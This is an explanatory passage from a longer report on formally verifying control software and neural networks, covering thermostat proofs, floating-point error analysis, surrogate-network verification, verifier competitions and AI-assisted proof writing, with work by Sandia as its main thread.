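Even an undamaged digital controller interacts with a physical world that changes continuously. In *Theorem-Proving Analysis of Digital Control Logic Interacting with Continuous Dynamics* (2015), Hulette, Armstrong and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to study a thermostat. At regular intervals, the thermostat compares the temperature with a threshold T\* and adds a pulse of heat H if the temperature is too low. Between pulses, the object cools toward the temperature of its surroundings.

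No device can always decide within a fixed time whether a continuously varying quantity is above a threshold. If the temperature is extremely close to T\*, the circuit may still be between 0 and 1 when it has to act. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport called this Buridan's Principle, after the story of a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay.

The model therefore allows a partial pulse. Mayo gave the equation, in which T(n) is the temperature above the surroundings just before the pulse at time n:

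T(t) = (T(n) + H·θ(T\* − T(n))) · e^(−α(t−n)), for n < t ≤ n + 1

Here α is the cooling rate and θ is the fraction of the pulse delivered. θ is 1 if the temperature is more than ε below the threshold, 0 if the temperature is more than ε above it, and any value from 0 to 1 in between.

The theorem states that if the temperature starts between A and B, it stays there. It requires B to be at least T\* + ε + H, and A to be positive and no more than either H/(e^α − 1) or (T\* − ε)e^(−α). The proof considers one interval at a time:

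1. If T(n) is below T\* − ε, the object gets a full pulse. Its temperature at the end of the interval is at least (A + H)e^(−α), which is at least A because A ≤ H/(e^α − 1).
2. If T(n) is T\* − ε or more, the object stays at or above (T\* − ε)e^(−α), and therefore above A, even without a pulse.
3. If T(n) is at most T\* + ε, even a full pulse brings it to no more than T\* + ε + H, which is within B.
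4. If T(n) is above T\* + ε, there is no pulse and the object only cools.

Each interval therefore ends within the range, and induction extends the result to all later times. Suppose the object loses 10 percent of its excess temperature over the surroundings per interval, the threshold is an excess of 20 degrees, a pulse adds 4 degrees and ε is 0.5. The guaranteed range is then an excess of 17.55 to 24.5 degrees. With a pulse of only 1 degree, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 9 degrees, because the heater couldn't keep up with the cooling.

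The proof assumes instantaneous pulses, a simple cooling law and constant surroundings. It also assumes that partial pulses are harmless near the threshold. The last assumption is reasonable for a heater, but a safety device that acted only partially could be dangerous.

### Rounding error

The thermostat proof and many proofs about neural networks use exact real numbers, but a processor can store only some of them. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighboring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. When distances are stored in meters, neighboring numbers are about 0.06 mm apart near 1 km and 2 m apart near 20,000 km. Sandia National Laboratories' *Improving assurance of high-consequence systems using formal methods and automated reasoning* (2025) illustrates the effect with a sphere viewed from these two distances.

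If a program adds half a meter to an object's position of 20,000 km, the nearest number it can store is still 20,000 km. After 1,000 such additions, the object has moved 500 m, but its computed position hasn't changed.

Dario and Pollard (2024), in *A Step-Function Abstract Domain for Granular Floating-Point Error Analysis*, built an analyzer that computes a worst-case bound automatically. The user supplies a C function and a range for each input. The analyzer then follows the calculation using ranges instead of single numbers, and updates an error bound at each operation. If x and y have errors of at most e₁ and e₂, the bounds are:

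- for x + y, e₁ + e₂ plus half the gap between neighboring numbers at the largest possible result;
- for x × y, |x|e₂ + |y|e₁ + e₁e₂ plus half that gap, using the largest possible |x| and |y|.

A single error bound for all outputs has to cover the worst case, so it can be far too large for small results. For 32-bit distances of up to 20,000 km, the worst error from one rounding is 1 m, but for results near 1 km it is only 0.03 mm. Dario and Pollard therefore split the range at each power of two, because the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers is constant within each piece, and compute a separate bound for each. On a graph, the bounds form a staircase, which is why they call the method a step-function domain. If two pieces overlap, the analyzer keeps the larger bound there.

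Rounding can also change a program's decisions. If the exact temperature is just above a threshold and the rounded one is just below it, the program takes the wrong branch and the final error can be very large. The analyzer looks for values where this could happen and includes the largest difference between the two branches in its error bound. *Satire* (2025), a newer tool for programs without loops, also measures how wide this range of values is and how far the result can jump.

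Dario and Pollard tested their analyzer on five standard functions in 64-bit arithmetic, and compared it with an established tool, Fluctuat, and with a million random inputs per function. Their running times on a MacBook were:

| Function | Fluctuat | Step functions | Pieces in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| rigidBody1 | 0.01 s | 0.43 s | 127 |
| sqroot | 0.01 s | 0.33 s | 50 |
| doppler1 | 0.02 s | 0.03 s | 37 |
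| sin | 0.02 s | 0.09 s | 398 |
| cav10 | 0.02 s | 0.23 s | 57 |

Fluctuat's overall bounds were generally tighter, but the step functions gave tighter bounds for some outputs. In rigidBody1, one set of test inputs produced an error larger than Fluctuat's bound, so that bound was wrong. Dario and Pollard could not find out why.

The step-function analyzer's error bounds are loose because it treats each x in a formula as if it could be a different number. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, it would calculate that x − x lies between −1 and 1. In the sine results, this led it to include outputs between about 1.06 and 1.15, which the function never produces. It gave an error bound of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ for those outputs and 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ for outputs around 0.02. Fluctuat keeps track of some relationships between values. The step-function analyzer also can't yet handle loops or function calls, which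 limits its use on controller code.

Sandia National Laboratories also lists Elaenia, an open-source tool for automated error analysis of numerical software in high-consequence systems. Kellison and Appel's *A Verification Toolchain for Numerical Programs* described VCFloat, which offers stronger assurance by generating rounding-error bounds together with proofs that Coq can check. They proposed combining these with proofs about the C code and the compiler, so that a single argument would connect the exact mathematics to the machine instructions. They had applied the approach to a program that solves a differential equation.

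Sandia has had more trouble with larger programs. In 2024 Pollard described an attempt to verify a Kalman filter, a program that estimates a quantity such as position by combining predictions with noisy measurements. Frama-C worked well for checking memory safety but less well for numerical accuracy and timing. In theory it can pass questions about rounding to a specialized prover, but this didn't work for most features of C. The Coq-based method was not feasible for the real code, so the team started with simpler filters in one to three dimensions. Sandia has since led work on better ways to specify rounding error with NASA, France's atomic energy commission and two other national laboratories.

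## Verifying neural networks and other learned components

Sandia's proofs about C code match each state in a model with conditions on the program's variables. This works because a programmer wrote the code from a design. A learned component gets its behavior from training on data and has no such design. A neural network's program does little besides multiply and add trained numbers, and an analyst usually can't match any of those numbers with a state in a model.

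### Choosing something to prove

Analysts instead have to state properties of the network's inputs and outputs. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) did this in *veriFIRE* for an airborne wildfire detector from the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The network examines a small infrared image and outputs a score for how likely the image is to show a fire. One property was that brightening the fire should never push the score below its original value. To check this, the team added a layer in front of the network that computes b + s·t, where b is a background image, t is a fire pattern and s is the brightness. This leaves s as the only input, and a verifier has to cover every value from 1 to 2.

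The verifier resolved all 2,011 cases within five minutes each. It proved the property in 1,134 and found a counterexample in the other 877, so in 44 percent of cases a brighter fire could lower the detector's confidence. Each proof covers only one background and one fire pattern, so it gives no guarantee for images from the next flight.

The specification is fuller when the network is a surrogate, a fast approximation that replaces a slower physical model. The network's output must then stay within some distance of the true value for every allowed input. Sandia has published a study on verifying such networks.

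### From a network to a solver

The method applies to networks made of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum a of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs y = max(0, a). If we knew which units were "on" (a above 0) and which were "off", the whole network would reduce to a linear formula. A mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent this choice with one yes/no variable z per unit. If a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four constraints describe the unit:

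- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ U·z
- y ≤ a − L·(1 − z)

When z is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal a. When z is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. A solver can then search for the input that makes the network's error as large as possible.

A network with 180 units has 2¹⁸⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, on/off patterns. To avoid trying them all, the solver first lets some of the yes/no variables take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the error for a whole group of patterns. If that limit is below an error the solver has already found, it can discard the group.

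Writing these constraints by hand is slow and error-prone. OMLT, a free toolkit from Imperial College London, Sandia and Carnegie Mellon University, generates them from a trained network. *OMLT* (Ceccon, Jalving and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a user can switch between three encodings of the same network, with 248, 308 and 428 constraints, by changing at most one line of code. The encoding that a solver handles fastest varies with the problem. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledged that specialized verifiers also work well for standard image-recognition checks. OMLT is more useful when the network is one part of a larger problem, such as the design of a chemical plant.

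### The reactor test

For example, suppose a surrogate with a single unit, max(0, 2x − 1), approximates the true function x² for x from 0 to 2. The weighted sum, 2x − 1, has bounds L = −1 and U = 3. When the unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and the error is x², which is at most 0.25. When it is on, the error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which reaches 1 at x = 2. The worst error, which such a check measures, is therefore 1.

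Now suppose that outputs above 1 are unacceptable, so no design would use inputs that produce them. Both x² ≤ 1 and 2x − 1 ≤ 1 limit x to at most 1. The worst error over the remaining inputs is 0.25. The surrogate is unchanged, but its largest errors were at the excluded inputs.

Haddad, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Neural Network Surrogates*, used this idea in three formulations, each of which finds the largest error over a different set of inputs:

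- V1 covers every input in the allowed range.
- V2 covers only inputs for which the true outputs meet the design's constraints.
- V3 covers only inputs for which the network's outputs meet them.

The relevant bound is the larger of V2 and V3. If the output limit in the small example is 3 instead of 1, V2 covers x up to about 1.73 and gives a worst error of 0.54. V3 also covers x = 2, where the network outputs 3 but the true value is 4, and gives an error of 1. An optimizer that relied on the surrogate would accept x = 2, so V2 alone would miss the most dangerous mistake. V3 alone can also be misleading, because a very poor network may reject almost every input and have small errors on the few that remain.

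The test case was a tank in which substances A and B react to form C, which then turns into the desired product D and a side product E. Two networks replaced the nonlinear formulas for the two reactions. The design problem was to find the shortest processing time that met targets for conversion and yield. The verification allowed the reaction rates to vary by 10 percent in either direction. V2 and V3 gave tighter error bounds than V1, and the worst errors shrank as the networks grew.

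Haddad and colleagues also solved the design problem with each size of network and compared the answers with the true optimum of 337.7 seconds:

| Nodes | Error in the optimized time |
|---|---|
| 45 | −4.29% |
| 90 | −3.17% |
| 135 | 0.99% |
| 180 | 0.05% |

If a negative error means that the network's time was too short, the designs from the two smaller networks would miss at least one target in a real reactor, because 337.7 seconds is the shortest time that meets them all. The percentages are not guarantees, because they compare solutions to only one design problem. V1, V2 and V3 bound the error over the whole range of inputs and reaction rates.

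This is an early result on a small example. The method requires a known true function that the solver can handle, and here the solver could also find the true optimum directly, so the surrogate wasn't necessary. Surrogates are most useful for simulations that take hours, but those may be too complicated to include in the verification problem. The result also depends on Gurobi, a commercial solver, being correct.

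The Sandia authors worked in Albuquerque and collaborated with partners at Georgia Tech and Carnegie Mellon. They were not part of the Livermore team that verifies weapon controllers. A fossil-energy program at the Energy Department paid for part of the work.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Gurobi and the processor that runs the network both compute with rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong. They studied MIPVerify, which tries to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter an image's classification. It encodes the classifier as a mixed-integer program and passes it to Gurobi.

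Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove this property. The network classifies one slightly altered version of the dimmed image correctly, but by a margin smaller than the network's rounding error. They found that version and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until the network misclassified it. MIPVerify had reported that no misclassified version existed. The attack worked on several implementations of the same network, which round differently, so a reliable proof must account for the exact program and processor. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures on unaltered test images.

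A safety margin could address this. If rounding changes each class's score by at most e, and a proof shows that the correct class always wins by more than 2e, the correct class will still win on the real processor. The rounding-error analyzers described earlier might supply e for a small network, but Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet applied such analysis to the millions of operations in a typical network. The solver's own rounding also needs a bound. As another solution, Jia and Rinard suggested networks that use only whole numbers.

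### What verifiers can handle

Eight teams entered the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems ranging from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, passes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer and splits the problem into subproblems only where the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 cases in the main track.

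A verifier that can process a large network may still be unable to prove much about it. Some questions about the 138-million-parameter classifier involve changes to a single pixel. The wildfire detector has only 92,481 parameters, but Refaeli and colleagues also asked whether it would detect a fire at any position within a pixel, with any realistic blur and any brightness in a given range. That question has four inputs instead of one, and it required a second network to imitate the blur. The results were 548 proofs, 212 counterexamples and 1,251 cases that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle in four hours. The team hasn't yet verified the blur network, so the 548 proofs depend on its accuracy.

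The verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The organizers eventually want every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that other software can check. Sandia would need such proofs to add a network to its chain from specification to hardware. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that work on formalizing networks, including in proof assistants, has developed separately from mainstream verifiers.

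Controllers are harder to verify than classifiers because each output affects the next input. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on 12 systems with neural controllers. One system was a cruise control whose network had five layers of 20 units. The task was to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down, with the starting speed known to within 0.2 meters per second. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) improved on earlier methods by reasoning both forward from the starting states and backward from the goal and the unsafe states. They noted that the most precise methods still scale poorly.

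Akinwande and colleagues prove "reach" and "avoid" properties, which resemble the "always" and "never" in Sandia's requirements but apply only to a fixed number of steps. A weapon controller must never act wrongly, however long it runs, and proving this requires an inductive argument like the one for the coffee maker. The 2026 competition included nine control tasks of this kind, with two to six state variables each.

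A limited search of public sources found no formal proof about a learned controller in a Sandia weapon. Pollard's publication list, which runs to 2025, doesn't include one either. Sandia may have unpublished work on the subject.

### Evidence instead of proof

The December 2023 workshop of the three weapons laboratories identified research gaps in formal methods for AI and in AI for formal methods, according to Pollard and colleagues. Sandia is also developing a way to judge AI models without proofs. Acquesta's *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (2024) described a five-year goal of working toward a certification process for trusted AI.

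The starting point is a framework that Sandia uses for physics simulations. Reviewers collect six kinds of evidence, such as comparisons with experiments and estimates of uncertainty, and rate each from 0 to 3. For uncertainty, level 0 means someone relied on judgment alone. Level 3, which is meant for decisions such as certification, requires a comprehensive analysis and independent peer review.

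Some of this transfers easily to machine learning, including validation against data. Verification is harder. For a simulation, it means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, but Acquesta pointed out that machine-learning models "do not start with equations". The adapted framework therefore adds categories such as the quality of the training data and how well people can explain the model's outputs. Acquesta considered scientific models the most natural place to begin. The reactor surrogate is a good example because its true equations are known.

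Such a review can give people good reasons to believe a model's predictions, but it can't rule out an exception. Exceptions are more likely in Sandia's applications, because the data are often sparse and the models must predict outside the range of the data. Meeting an always/never requirement would need further protection.

### A proven gate around a network

In their 2023 call for research, Morris Wright and colleagues asked for ways to build highly assured systems from unverified parts, such as commercial off-the-shelf components. They explained that cost and performance pressures favor such parts. They didn't mention neural networks, but the same approach could apply to them. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods could put guaranteed boundaries on AI systems.

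One such design puts a small, proven gate between the network and the hardware. Suppose a dishwasher uses a network to control when it sprays, based on camera images of the dishes. The gate turns on the pump only if the network signals for it and the door sensor reads "shut", so, as in the first dishwasher example, the pump is off whenever the sensor reads "open". The proof holds for every network, even a badly trained or sabotaged one.

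But the gate can't make the dishwasher wash the dishes. A network that never requested water would satisfy the "never" requirement. The designers could add a timer that starts the wash if the network hasn't done so within ten minutes. But if a simple rule can decide when the machine must act, the network isn't needed for that decision. If no such rule exists, the "always" requirement still depends on the network.

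The "never" half also has conditions:

- The network must have no other way to control the pump, for example through shared memory.
- The gate must be able to recognize danger without a network of its own. It can read a door sensor, but it couldn't enforce "never spray a wooden spoon" without some way to recognize wooden spoons.
- The gate must act early enough. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so a gate that stepped in 10 meters from an obstacle would be too late. It has to block any command that would leave the car without enough room to stop.

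The gate's own hardware can fail too, so it would need the protections against bit flips and broken sensors described earlier.

### AI that writes proofs and specifications

AI could also reduce the labor that Sandia's proofs require. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested language models on 423 formal specifications in the proof assistant Lean. The models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0 percent of them when it could search Lean's mathematics library and make up to 50 calls per problem, including attempts at a solution. Yao concluded that the field needs harder tests drawn from modern code.

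The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because Lean's kernel checks every proof. AI can also write the verification tools. People built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 network-verification competition, largely by giving instructions to an AI. The organizers recorded no incorrect answers from it, but that is weaker evidence than a checked proof, since a false claim that a property holds may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

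Specifications are riskier to delegate to an AI, because no kernel can check them against the English requirements. The AI could easily write an empty formula like the one for the coffee maker, and people would still have to catch it.

In *AI based Formal Specification for Scientific Security* (Evans, Pollard and colleagues, 2021), Sandia staff proposed a different way to get specifications, which was to learn a formal model from an existing program's source code or from tens of thousands of its recorded inputs and outputs. One technique they mentioned, Angluin's algorithm, tries chosen input sequences, guesses a state machine that explains the results, and corrects the guess whenever it doesn't match the program's behavior.

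A model learned this way describes what the program does, including its errors. If an old dishwasher sprays briefly with the door open after a power cut, an accurate learned model will include that behavior. An analyst could find the error by checking the model against the requirement, but someone would still have to write the requirement. Evans and colleagues reported no results. The 2023 call included a similar idea, learning models of older high-consequence systems to find their vulnerabilities.

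Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another Energy Department laboratory, has compared how well 12 language models prepare code for formal verification, but its project summary gives no scores. The April 2026 job advertisement suggests that Sandia still had to evaluate using AI to draft formal models.
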